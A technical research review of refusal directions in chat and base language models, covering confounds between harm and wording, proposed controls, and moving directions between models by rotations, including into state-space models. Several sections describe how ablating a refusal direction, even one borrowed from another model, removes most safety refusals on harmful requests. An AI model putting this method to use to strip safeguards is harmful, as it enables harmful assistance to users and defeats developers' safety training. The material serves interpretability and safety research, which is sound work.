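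An addition half as long as the base direction gives a cosine of 0.89, one of equal length gives 0.71, and one twice as long gives 0.45. The square of the cosine is the share of the chat direction's squared length that lies along the base direction, so at 0.45, 20% comes from the base model and the rest is new.

A cosine of 0.45 is nearly 30 times the 0.016 typical of random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. It would pass any significance test against chance, even though most of the direction came from fine-tuning. Such a test can show that the two directions are related without showing that they do the same thing.

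Random vectors are also too weak a baseline because activations don't spread evenly across dimensions. If the differences between prompts lay mostly within 50 dimensions, two unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of 1/√50, or 0.14. Altaf makes a similar point about weights. By one measure of structure, the difference between the two unrelated OLMo 2 models was about as far from random noise as a real fine-tuning update was.

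### A base model that never refused

In a toy example, a model's residual stream has two axes. The first coordinate is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Later layers write an apology if the second coordinate is at least 0.4. The model learned both axes in pretraining, because people write about harm and apologise, but it did not learn to link them. Fine-tuning introduces a block that adds half of the first coordinate to the second.

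After that block, a harmful request gives (1, 0) in the base model and (1, 0.5) in the chat model, while a harmless request gives (0, 0) in both. The directions are therefore (1, 0) and (1, 0.5). Fine-tuning added *D* = (0, 0.5), which is perpendicular to the base direction and half as long, so the cosine between the two models' directions is 0.89.

| Model and input | Intervention | Activation | Reply |
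|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, harmful request | None | (1, 0.5) | Apology |
| Base model, harmful request | None | (1, 0) | No apology |
| Base model, harmless request | Add the chat direction | (1, 0.5) | Apology |
| Base model, harmless request | Add the base direction | (1, 0) | No apology |
| Base model, harmful request | Ablate the base direction | (0, 0) | No apology, as before |

This base model passes the two tests that people most often cite, even though it has never refused a harmful request. Its direction closely resembles the chat model's, and steering with the chat direction makes it apologise. The chat direction works because it includes the 0.5 of apology, which supplies the output of the link that the base model lacks. Steering with the base model's own direction shows that this link is missing, since it makes a harmless request look harmful but produces no apology. Ablation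 also shows this, because it has no refusals to remove.

Ablation is more reliable with the base model's own direction than with the chat model's. Suppose the prompt format makes the base model apologise for everything, so that harmful requests give (1, 0.5) and harmless ones give (0, 0.5). The base model's own direction is then still (1, 0). Ablating the chat direction turns (1, 0.5) into (0, 0) and stops the apology, even though harm did not cause it. Ablating the base direction leaves (0, 0.5), so the model still apologises.

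Real base models only partly match the toy. The base version of OLMo 2 1B, which Labunets tested, comes closest. The Qwen and Gemma base models that Kissane and colleagues tested do not match it, because ablation removed refusals the models had produced on their own. In these two models, some link between harm and refusal existed before fine-tuning, whatever text it came from.

LLaMA 1's ablation result matches the toy model's, but LLaMA 1 refused too selectively to have had no link between harm and refusal. It must have had another route from harm to refusal that ablating this direction does not block. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the base and chat directions was very low, compared with 0.89 in the toy model, so fine-tuning seems to have changed the direction much more than the toy model assumes.

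### What a shared basis does not explain

A good objection to the shared-coordinates reading is that a shared basis makes two directions comparable but does not make them point the same way. If pretraining had supplied no axis for harm in the toy model, fine-tuning would have had to create one, and the base and chat directions would have had little in common. The low cosine in Llama-3.1-8B suggests that this can happen, assuming that fine-tuning left the coordinates in place there as it did in the pairs Sweeney tested.

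A shared basis does not guarantee that an intervention will transfer. Sweeney trained small sets of add-on weights to classify the sentiment of film reviews and moved them unaltered between Qwen2.5 1.5B and its maths version. The set trained on the maths model raised the base model's accuracy from 54.9% to 84.4%. The set trained on the base model raised the maths model's accuracy only from 63.0% to 65.4%, and realigning the coordinates first did not help. The basis was the same in both directions, so something else about the models must determine whether a transfer works.

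High similarity therefore shows that the chat model inherited something, because the base model must already separate harmful from harmless requests along a similar direction. If the chat direction also makes the base model refuse, the base model must already be able to turn that vector into an apology. The shared-coordinates reading is wrong if it treats both results as mere by-products of the basis. But neither result shows that the base model connected harm to refusal by itself, since the toy model has both without that connection. If fine-tuning only strengthened an existing refusal direction, the two models' directions should be similar, but similarity alone doesn't show that this happened.

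Chat models also inherit behaviour from their pretraining run in a way that a shared basis cannot easily explain. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compares how often chat models fail to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. These rates correlated at 0.984 between chat models from the same pretraining run and at 0.811 between those from different runs on the same data. Rotating a model's internal coordinates does not change its answers, so a difference in basis could affect these rates only indirectly, for instance because Adam's updates during fine-tuning depend on the choice of axes. More probably, each pretraining run produces a different way of representing requests, and fine-tuning builds refusal on that representation. This could happen whether or not the base model refused anything.

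## What the extracted direction contains: harmful topics, wording or refusal

A base model may separate harmful from harmless requests along its chat model's direction without representing harm at all, because the two sets of requests also differ in other ways. The harmful requests are about topics such as weapons, fraud and drugs, which mostly don't appear in the harmless ones. Researchers also tend to take the two sets from different collections, written in different styles. A model may also represent which requests could hurt someone, and a chat model is about to refuse one set and answer the other. Subtracting the model's average activations on one set from those on the other mixes topic, wording, recognised harm and refusal into one vector. A base model can share everything in that vector except refusal.

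The usual method for extracting a refusal direction can't separate harm from refusal. Arditi and colleagues used the first token of the reply to estimate whether a model would refuse, then dropped harmful prompts that it would probably answer and harmless prompts that it would probably refuse. This filtering is sensible for finding a vector that controls refusal, but harm and refusal always occur together in the prompts that remain.

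The average activation of each group of prompts, written $\bar h$, shows what this does to a comparison with a base model. For a chat model, the direction splits into two parts:

$$\bar h_{\text{harmful, refused}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless, answered}} = \underbrace{(\bar h_{\text{harmful, refused}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful, answered}})}_{\text{outcome}} + \underbrace{(\bar h_{\text{harmful, answered}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless, answered}})}_{\text{request}}$$

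If a base model never refuses, the same method extracts only the part of the direction that comes from the request. A high cosine similarity between the base and chat models' directions could then just mean that this part makes up most of the chat model's direction.

### How much wording can explain

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* describes a direction that was meant to represent harm but mostly captured how the prompt ended. It was the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, measured at the last token of the request in chat models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of the runs, the identity of the prompt's last token explained 97–99% of the variance along the direction. This is probably because 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones.

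In these chat models, the refusal direction, taken after the user's turn, was more closely related to refusing than the harm direction was. At the last token before the reply, the ending of the request explained 19–57% of the variance. The researchers also compared pairs of chat models from different pretraining runs, to see whether the model with the larger component along its refusal direction refused a given prompt more often. The correlation was 0.575, and 0.580 after they removed the effect of the request's last token. For the harm direction, it never exceeded 0.14.

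Vocabulary alone can also separate many harmful prompts from harmless ones. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, trained a classifier that saw only which words and word pairs a prompt contained. On new prompts from the same sources, it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 96–98% of the time. On reworded prompts, such as a harmless request for synonyms for "murder" to use in an essay, its score fell to 75%. A linear classifier trained on chat models' activations at the end of the request scored 81% on the reworded prompts, about the same as one that used text embeddings from a small separate model (79%).

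Zhou and colleagues used base models' activations to tell malicious from normal prompts with over 95% accuracy, but the prompts' wording alone might explain most of that accuracy. Even an untrained network's activations can separate such prompts almost perfectly, which weakens the evidence from base models.

### Harm and refusal at different positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate recognition of harm from refusal in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They noticed that these models refuse harmful requests much less often when the markers that follow the user's text are removed. The model has already processed the whole request by its last word, so they suspected that refusal forms afterwards, at the markers.

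One test used harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused, which the usual extraction method discards. At the last token of the request, the model's activations for answered harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last marker before the reply, they were closer to those for other answered requests. Activations for refused harmless requests were closer to those for other harmless requests at the first position and to those for other refused requests at the second.

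Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction by taking a difference of average activations at each of two token positions. They report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the directions in Llama 2, although some of the difference between them may come from using different positions. Steering with either direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

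In a further experiment, the researchers gave a model a request, such as one to make a cake, then asked whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

The result for harmfulness is convincing. The harmfulness direction makes the model refuse when it has to reply to the request, but answer affirmatively when it is asked whether the request is harmful, so the direction can't just be making negative words more likely. A direction that captured only punctuation would be unlikely to have this effect either. The result for refusal is weaker because "No" is the correct answer when the request is about a cake, and it is also a word used to refuse. When the request was to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction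 changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No". A reader of the LessWrong post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" is not refusing. The researchers agreed that the direction may work by producing refusal words, which is shallower than deciding to decline.

Mishra and colleagues tested the distinction in 15 chat models with a better control. Some prompts look so alarming that most models refuse them, so a score based only on a prompt's wording will partly predict any model's refusals. They therefore compared pairs of models on only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Their statistic is 0 if a score depends only on the prompt, and rises if each model's score follows its own refusals. It reached 0.45 for the model's own probability of starting with a refusal word. For a harm score like that of Zhao and colleagues, it reached 0.04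 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the last marker, so the difference between the positions remained with this control.

What a direction captures also depends on the layer. At the last marker, scores from the first 40% of the layers were as weakly related to a model's own refusals as scores from the end of the request, and the relationship strengthened from about the middle of the network. The direction that Arditi and colleagues chose for Llama-3 8B came from layer 12 of 32, or 38% of the way up, and from an earlier marker. It may therefore reflect the request more than the model's decision, even though ablating it stops refusals. A base model could have a very similar vector at that layer whether or not it ever refuses.

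The harm and refusal directions are not completely separate. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), readings along the two rose and fell together. On a scale set by 10,000 harmless prompts, harmful requests the model answered scored 2.5 to 3.1 standard deviations along the refusal direction, and those it refused scored 6.3 to 8.3. More explicit requests could raise both readings.

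We should also expect a chat model's refusals to depend on its representation of harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) replaced parts of the activations that represent moral concepts and measured the effect on refusal. Replacing the harm direction alone produced nearly the full effect. Any effect that remained without it was too small for the experiment to detect reliably. Under the inherited-ingredients reading, fine-tuning creates this dependence, but these experiments used chat models, so they can't show when it formed.

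### Comparing refused with answered requests

Joad and colleagues more directly estimated the part of the direction tied to whether the model refused, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They grouped prompts by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them, then subtracted one group's average from another's.

| Contrast | What differs | Cosine between separate samples | Cosine with the standard direction |
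|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful minus answered harmless (standard) | Request and outcome | 0.92 | n/a |
| Refused harmful minus answered harmful | Mainly outcome | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Refused harmless minus answered harmless | Mainly outcome | 0.77 | 0.10 |

The researchers computed the standard contrast from one random sample of 32 prompts per group and used it as the reference. The standard contrast from other samples had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with this reference, while the contrast between refused and answered harmless prompts had only 0.21.

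Noise does not explain the low figures. If re-estimating two directions from fresh samples gives cosines of 0.92 and 0.77 with the originals, noise would lower the cosine between identical underlying directions only to about √(0.92 × 0.77) = 0.84. Correcting for this noise raises the measured 0.10 to 0.10 / 0.84 = 0.12, so the directions are still almost perpendicular. Joad and colleagues conclude that the standard direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, not a general refusal axis.

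This is good evidence that the request part dominates in this model, but the outcome part is less clear. The other two contrasts should resemble each other if both isolated the same decision to refuse, but their cosine was only about 0.28. This may be because a model refuses harmless requests for different reasons, or because the refused and answered prompts differ in wording. The choice of prompts matters, since the cosine for refused harmless prompts rose from 0.10 to 0.39 when the reference direction came from XSTest, a collection that includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

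The choice of prompts also affects interventions. On a common set of harmful prompts that Gemma refused, ablating a direction extracted from any one of 11 prompt sets stopped at most 14.1% of refusals, while ablating a direction built from all 11 stopped 81.1%. The gap was smaller in the Llama and Qwen models tested.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

A chat model can also refuse because it doesn't know the answer. Harm plays no part in such a refusal, so anything it shares with a safety refusal is a better candidate for refusal itself. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using 213 sets of four prompts with closely matched topics and wording. For example, the prompts in one set might ask how to find a phone number. One names a fictional target, so the model can't know the answer, and another names a real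 and sensitive one. Each is paired with a control prompt that differs as little as possible and that the model should answer.

The experiment used the chat versions of Llama-3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a version of each that had been further fine-tuned on both knowledge and safety refusals. The analysis included only prompt sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended. Subtracting each control's activations from those of its matching refusal prompt gave a knowledge direction and a safety direction. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across the models.

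Son and colleagues also tested whether shared sentence templates made the activations for the two refusal prompts similar. They reasoned that if templates alone were responsible, the two control prompts should be at least as similar, because they share the same structure. The controls were more similar at every layer. This is what the template explanation predicts, although Son and colleagues take it as ruling templates out. The subtraction guards against template effects better, because it cancels most of what a refusal prompt shares with its control.

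A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also identified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. In the last layers, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry", while one refusal direction was more associated with uncertainty and the other with law or privacy. Adding either refusal direction to the activations generally made the models refuse more.

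Cosines of 0.70 or more are hard to reconcile with the 0.10 that Joad and colleagues found for refused harmless prompts. Matched wording and consistent behaviour probably gave Son and colleagues a cleaner measure of refusal. But their controls also replaced an unusual or sensitive target with an ordinary one, so the shared direction might partly reflect that change. Running the same prompts through the matching base models would help to check this. If a base model answered all four versions and still gave a cosine of 0.75, the shared direction could not be refusal.

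A shared direction for declining might also explain why steering LLaMA 1 with its own direction often produced "incompetent refusals".

### Controls for a base model

These results suggest four controls for anyone who compares a base model's direction with its chat model's:

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts matched in topic and wording | Vocabulary, style and punctuation | Recognised harm and refusal |
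| Refused and answered requests of similar harmfulness | Harm and topic | Refusal and whatever prompted it, such as blunter wording |
| Shuffled labels | Similarity that any two groups of prompts would show | All real differences between the groups |
| Split-half reliability | Sampling noise | All stable differences, including punctuation |

Shuffling the labels is especially useful because base and chat models share a basis. Suppose researchers split the prompts into two groups at random, use the same split for both models, and subtract one group's average from the other's in each model. The resulting directions are meaningless, but they will still be similar if the two models represent each prompt in much the same way. Researchers therefore have to compare the cosine between the refusal directions with the cosine between these shuffled directions, as well as with the near-zero cosine between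 random vectors. Shuffling also provides a baseline for classifiers. In the study by Son and colleagues, a classifier that detected refusal of either kind scored about 0.45 higher than its shuffled-label version, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that distinguished the two kinds scored only 0.11 higher than its shuffled-label version.

Researchers test split-half reliability by computing the direction twice, from separate halves of the prompts. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, the prompts' positions along the two refusal directions correlated at 0.993 to 0.999. This shows that 128 prompts per group are enough to estimate the direction consistently, but not what the direction represents, since a direction that tracked full stops would be just as reliable. Changing the source of the prompts is a harder test. Joad and colleagues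 found that directions from small samples of the standard contrast had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a direction from the same large pool, but only 0.70 with one from XSTest.

*Harmfulness directions in OLMo* computes harm directions at successive training checkpoints, always with the same harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. This makes the checkpoints comparable, but any difference in style between the Alpaca prompts and the harmful ones affects every direction. The directions could then look stable across training partly because the model represents that difference in style consistently.

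Comparing refused with answered requests would be the most informative control, but it is the hardest to run in a base model. If the model refuses 2% of harmful requests, researchers need about 6,400 to find 128 refusals, and those 128 may be unusually blunt or worded like a conversation with an assistant. The base models that Kissane and colleagues studied refused about half of the harmful requests, so balanced groups should be easier to collect from them.

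Labelling the replies is also difficult. Mishra and colleagues checked 135 replies to harmful requests that a search for stock refusal phrases had counted as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals in different words. They also repeated a step that Zhao and colleagues used to find harmful requests the model accepts, which was to remove the markers after the user's text. In Llama-3 8B, this increased the "accepted" group from 39 to 226 requests. But across 18 models, refusals fell because the replies became incoherent, and compliance did not rise. Base models often ramble or repeat the instruction, so we can learn even less about them from a "not refused" label.

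When replies are sampled, a base model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. The activation just before the reply is the same both times, so sorting individual replies into refusals and answers puts identical activations in both groups. Researchers can avoid this by sampling many replies to each prompt and then, among prompts with similar content and wording, looking for a direction that predicts how often the model refuses.

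## Directions moved between separately pretrained models

A refusal direction may transfer between a chat model and its base model because the two refuse in the same way or because they use the same basis, and comparing them can't show which. Models from separate pretraining runs don't share a basis, so researchers can use them as a control. If two such models refuse in the same way but a refusal direction does not transfer between them, similar refusal mechanisms are not enough for transfer. If the direction works after researchers rotate it into the other model's coordinates, the two models probably organise refusal similarly.

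### Twelve chat models from three pretraining runs

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* has the cleanest version of this control. Its twelve chat models come from three base models with a billion weights each, which an earlier project, DataDecide, pretrained on the same data. The pretraining runs differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the text. The fine-tuning runs all used the same examples, including the safety data, and differed only in the order of those examples.

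Ablating the refusal direction extracted from each of the twelve chat models raised the average share of replies that were not refusals from 26.4% to 94.1% on plainly worded harmful requests. A classifier judged whether each reply was a refusal, and a reply can count as "not a refusal" without giving harmful help. Ablating a random direction in three of the models changed the share by at most 2.5 percentage points.

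Next, they ablated a direction borrowed from a different model and compared the effects using the *relative rise*:

$$T = \frac{v_{\text{borrowed}} - v_{\text{none}}}{v_{\text{own}} - v_{\text{none}}}$$

Here *v* is the share of replies that are not refusals after ablating the borrowed direction, the model's own direction or nothing. A relative rise of 1 means the borrowed direction removes refusal as fully as the model's own, and 0 means it has no effect. In one model, the share was 23.4% with no ablation and 95.4% after ablating the model's own direction, a rise of 72 points. Ablating a rotated direction from another run gave a relative rise of 0.787, so the share rose by about 57 points, to about 80%.

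| Direction ablated | Mean relative rise | Range over the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| From the same base model, fine-tuned in a different order | 1.007 | 0.810 to 1.264 |
| From another pretraining run, unrotated | 0.003 | −0.018 to 0.025 |
| From another pretraining run, rotated | 0.903 | 0.427 to 1.200 |
| From another pretraining run, with a rotation fitted on mismatched prompts | 0.043 | −0.117 to 0.289 |

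Directions transferred between chat models from the same base model with no average loss. An unrotated direction had no effect when moved between separately pretrained models, even though these models had the same architecture, pretraining data and safety training, and had all learned to refuse. Its cosine with the receiving model's own direction was between −0.019 and 0.032.

The researchers also compared directions at one fixed layer and token position. The average cosine was 0.947 between chat models from the same base model and −0.021 between those from different pretraining runs. If each direction consists of a part that both models share and a perpendicular part of its own, in the same proportions, a cosine of 0.947 means that the shared part makes up about 95% of the squared length. The order of the fine-tuning examples therefore hardly affects the direction. But the shared part need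 not come from the base model, because both rounds of fine-tuning used the same examples and could have added the same new component.

### Fitting the rotation

To move a direction between runs, researchers need to know how one model's coordinates correspond to the other's. They give both models the same text and record pairs of activations, *a<sub>i</sub>* from the donor and *b<sub>i</sub>* from the receiving model, with each model's average subtracted. The *Procrustes rotation* is the matrix that brings the pairs as close together as possible without changing any lengths or angles:

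$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \sum_i \lVert R a_i - b_i \rVert^2$$

Researchers find $R$ exactly by computing the matrix $C = \sum_i b_i a_i^\top$, taking its singular value decomposition $C = U \Sigma V^\top$, and setting $R = U V^\top$. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where the models' directions were (3, 4) and (−4, 3), this procedure would find the 90-degree turn from the activations alone.

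*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* fits the rotation on 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions that were not used to find the refusal directions. Using every token position except the first gave 12,691 pairs of activations. The researchers decided in advance to count a rotated direction as working if its relative rise was at least 0.5 and at least 0.3 above that of the mismatched rotation. The rotated direction met this standard in 11 of the 12 models. The results had the same order on jailbreak prompts, where an average of 48.9% of replies were not refusals with no ablation, 48.2% with the unrotated direction ablated, 93.8% with the rotated one ablated and 96.3% with the model's own ablated.

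About half of the pairs used to fit the rotation came from chat-template tokens, the fixed markers that appear in every prompt. The refusal directions also come from these positions. For the four chat models built on one of the base models, the rotated direction had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.96 with the model's own direction. When the researchers fitted the rotation without the template tokens, the cosine fell to between 0.12 and 0.30. The close match in these models therefore depends on tokens that exist only because of the chat format. A rotation fitted on ordinary text might not map the refusal direction nearly as well.

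The effect of a rotated direction also doesn't rise with its alignment as expected. In three models, the rotated direction had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the closest of the model's own candidate directions, and the relative rise was 0.90 to 1.20. In three others, the cosine was above 0.9 and the relative rise was 0.59 to 0.79. This is odd because ablating a direction that has cosine *c* with another removes a fraction *c*² of the component along that other direction, which is a quarter at 0.5 and over four fifths at 0.9.

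If removing part of the component is enough to stop most refusals, a ceiling could explain the strong effect at 0.5, but not the weak effect above 0.9. The rotated directions may act partly on other directions that control refusal, since Wollschläger and colleagues found that a model can have several. The researchers conclude that a rotation can transport the donor's direction, but that the result is "not shown to be the target's own".

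### Why use a rotation

A more flexible alternative is to fit an unrestricted matrix by ridge regression, which finds the matrix that best predicts one model's activations from the other's while penalising large entries. Such a map can stretch some axes and change the angles between them, so it can match representations that differ in shape. Suppose one model represents harm along (1, 0) and apology along (0, 1), while another represents them along (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The matrix

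$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

carries both directions across exactly. No rotation can do so, because the two directions are 90 degrees apart in the first model and 37 degrees apart in the second. If a rotation does carry many directions across, the angles between them must be about the same in both models.

Earlier work on moving refusal between models used flexible maps. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) used a learned map to transfer refusal between models of different sizes, which shows that such a map can produce a working direction in the receiving model. But the map may have built the receiving model's own refusal direction instead of carrying over the donor's, as Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) point out in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*.

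Some random directions came out of the ridge maps with a cosine as high as 0.515 with the receiving model's refusal direction, which is evidence that a ridge map can send unrelated directions towards refusal. Everything a ridge map produces is a weighted sum of the receiving model's activations from the fitting data. If those activations differ mainly between harmful and harmless requests, the map will tend to send any direction towards the refusal direction. A rotation can't do this to every direction, because it keeps perpendicular directions perpendicular.

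For any two directions, there is a rotation that turns one into the other, so Bosco and Srinivasan's further claim that a rotation has "no freedom to synthesize a direction" is too strong for a test of a single direction. A rotation is restrictive only when it has to carry several directions at once, or directions that didn't influence the fit. Here the refusal direction probably did influence the fit, because both studies fitted their rotations on harmful and harmless requests.

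To see why this matters, suppose that the only thing two models' activations have in common is which requests are harmful. With equal numbers of each kind, the activations are

$$a_i = \tfrac{1}{2} s_i\, r_A + \text{noise}, \qquad b_i = \tfrac{1}{2} s_i\, r_B + \text{noise}$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two models' refusal directions. If the noise in one model is unrelated to the noise in the other, it mostly cancels in the sum over *n* prompts, leaving

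$$C = \sum_i b_i a_i^\top \approx \frac{n}{4}\, r_B\, r_A^\top$$

The rotation computed from this matrix turns $r_A$ towards $r_B$, whatever either direction represents. One might be about punctuation and the other about danger.

Fitting the rotation on mismatched prompts doesn't rule out the possibility that shared labels alone explain the transfer. A random shuffle pairs about half of the harmful requests with harmless ones, which removes the shared labels along with everything else the models have in common. A better control would shuffle harmful requests only among themselves, and likewise harmless ones. If the rotation still mapped the refusal direction from one model to the other, the labels alone would be enough to produce the result.

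Researchers could also leave harmful requests out of the fit. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions in models that use software tools, fits a ridge map from a small model to a larger one in the same family using only harmless inputs. Harmless inputs would also work for fitting a rotation.

The real fits contain much more than the labels. In the study of twelve models, most of the activations came from different words at different positions, and matching those across models requires the models to agree a great deal. So the calculation shows only that moving the refusal direction successfully is, on its own, weaker evidence than it looks. Directions that played no part in the fit are a better test, but for those we have to look at concepts other than refusal.

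### Other concepts in separately pretrained base models

McCann compared nine base models from separate runs of Pythia 70M, all trained on the Pile. The distance between a rotation and no rotation at all satisfies

$$\lVert R - I \rVert^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$$

where tr(*R*) adds up the entries on the diagonal, each of which says how far a coordinate in one model corresponds to the same coordinate in the other. With 512 dimensions and no correspondence, the distance should be √1024 = 32. McCann's average was 31.99.

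One test trained a dictionary of directions to reconstruct one run's activations, then applied it to another run. Without a rotation, it did worse at most layers than guessing the average activation. After a rotation, it explained 85–99% of the variance. Individual entries matched less well. The rotation raised the correlation between when an entry was active in one run and when it was active in the other from almost zero to only 0.25–0.44.

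McCann also made steering vectors for sentiment, for names and for large versus small numbers. When added without rotation to a model from another training run, these vectors changed its predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed those of the model they came from. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure counts any change in the predictions, so the vectors may have just disrupted the model. In the study of twelve models, a refusal direction from another run had no such effect, possibly because the study ablated the direction instead of adding it. Ablating a direction that has no role in the model usually removes little, whereas steering always adds a vector of the chosen length. McCann's steering tests on Pythia used only unrotated vectors, so they show that copying a vector between runs fails, but not that rotating it first would work.

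Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested rotated steering vectors in 17 base models from five families. For each of several thousand words, they found the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two models on the directions for 6,000 words, then used it to map the directions for 300 other words from one model to the other.

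Steering towards one word also changes the probability of others. For example, steering towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow therefore compared how the rotated vector and the receiving model's own vector for the same word affected 2,499 other words. Halfway through the layers, the rank correlation between the two patterns of effects was 0.78 with the rotation and 0.85 with the best linear map. Near the end of the network, it was 0.72 with the rotation and 0.78 with the linear map. When they fitted the rotation on shuffled words, the correlation was zero or below.

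This avoids the problem with the refusal experiments, because the test words did not influence the rotation. It is good evidence that separately pretrained base models arrange the directions for producing words similarly. If that includes words such as "sorry" and "cannot", base models from different runs share one component of refusal. But Murphy and Brostow tested single words, and a model can have a direction for "sorry" without connecting it to harm.

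Murphy and Brostow's explanation starts from the fact that a model with normalisation computes the same function in a rotated basis but not in a stretched one. The model's function therefore fixes the angles between its directions. Two models could still have different angles, but Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the angles agree because the models learn the same relations among concepts from different samples of the same world.

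Activations can be moved even between models trained on different languages. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared models that had each learned a single language from a separate collection of text. They used pairs of translated sentences to fit a rotation from one model's activations to another's. When they replaced an activation in a German model with a rotated one from an English model, the German model usually changed its answer about a country's capital to the English model's. More flexible maps reproduced the activations more closely but were worse at matching sentences with their translations. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), a rotation was also the best of several methods for moving steering vectors between models, though the moved vectors scored 5.6 points lower on steering effectiveness than vectors computed in the receiving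 model.

### From transformers to state-space models

Bosco and Srinivasan moved refusal directions between models with different architectures. Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model, has no attention and updates a running summary of the text, called its state, one token at a time. The study also includes RWKV-6, which is similarly recurrent, and Zamba2, which combines state-space layers with attention. The three models come from different developers and had separate safety training.

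The researchers took refusal directions from Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, rotated them and ablated them in these three models. They measured the share of harmful requests that got a reply a separate classifier judged unsafe:

| Receiving model and place of ablation | Direction from | No ablation | Rotated direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, layer output | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
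| Falcon-Mamba, layer output | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6, recurrent output | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space output | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The Falcon-Mamba result is the most convincing. Ablating the model's own direction gave 41.5%, about the same as the rotated directions, and the replies remained coherent. In RWKV-6, even a random direction had a large effect, so the effect of ablation there may come partly from damage to the model. When directions were moved the other way, from Falcon-Mamba into Mistral, 92.5% of replies counted as unsafe, but only 3% of those were coherent. Bosco and Srinivasan rightly leave that result out of their argument.

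The transfer to Falcon-Mamba succeeded only when the researchers standardised the activations, dividing each coordinate by its typical spread. With a rotation fitted on the raw activations, the directions from Llama and Mistral reached cosines of only 0.68 and 0.35 with Falcon-Mamba's own, and ablating them had little effect. After standardising, the cosines rose to 0.998. Standardising is reasonable when two architectures work at different scales, but it stretches the axes before the rotation, so the whole procedure is somewhat more flexible than a pure rotation. In the study of twelve models, standardising made little difference, with a mean relative rise of 0.888 instead of 0.903.

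Bosco and Srinivasan also moved a classifier for harmful requests from Llama into Falcon-Mamba. They left out one category of request at a time, such as privacy or discrimination, and fitted everything on the rest. The classifier from Llama did well and badly on the same categories as one trained on Falcon-Mamba itself, with a correlation of 0.99. This shows that the two classifiers ended up nearly identical, but it doesn't show that a common representation is the reason. Any classifier that points almost the same way as Falcon-Mamba's own will make almost the same mistakes, however the researchers arrived at it. A map that had merely found Falcon-Mamba's own direction would therefore produce the same pattern of easy and hard categories, though Bosco and Srinivasan argue that it wouldn't.

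In five base versions of Mamba, with 130 million to 7 billion weights, a classifier could tell harmful from harmless requests even when the two sets matched in sentence structure and wording. It ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 89–99% of the time, while a classifier that used only surface features did little better than chance. These models had no safety training, so pretraining alone gave them some representation that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

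Codestral-Mamba 7B, a model for writing code, had received only light safety training and rarely refused. A classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly using the model's activations, but steering the model along the difference between the two sets of activations never made it refuse. Low-strength steering left the output unchanged, and stronger steering turned it into gibberish. The inherited-ingredients reading predicts this result for a model in which fine-tuning has not connected harm to refusal. However, this is only one model, and steering might have failed to produce refusals because of its training on code.

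### What transfer reveals about ancestry and structure

A refusal direction works without rotation or other adjustment in another model from the same pretraining run, but not in a model from a different run, even when both models learned from the same data and seem to refuse by similar means. Transfer without adjustment is therefore a sign that two models came from the same pretraining run. This supports the central claim of the shared-coordinates reading, that a chat model's refusal direction works in a base model partly because the chat model is a modified copy of that base model.

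In these experiments, common ancestry was necessary for a refusal direction to transfer without rotation, but it wasn't sufficient. The base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B are closely related, yet their refusal directions had a very low cosine similarity. A match between a chat model's direction and its base model's also isn't evidence of a shared refusal mechanism, because models with similar mechanisms but different ancestry show no match.

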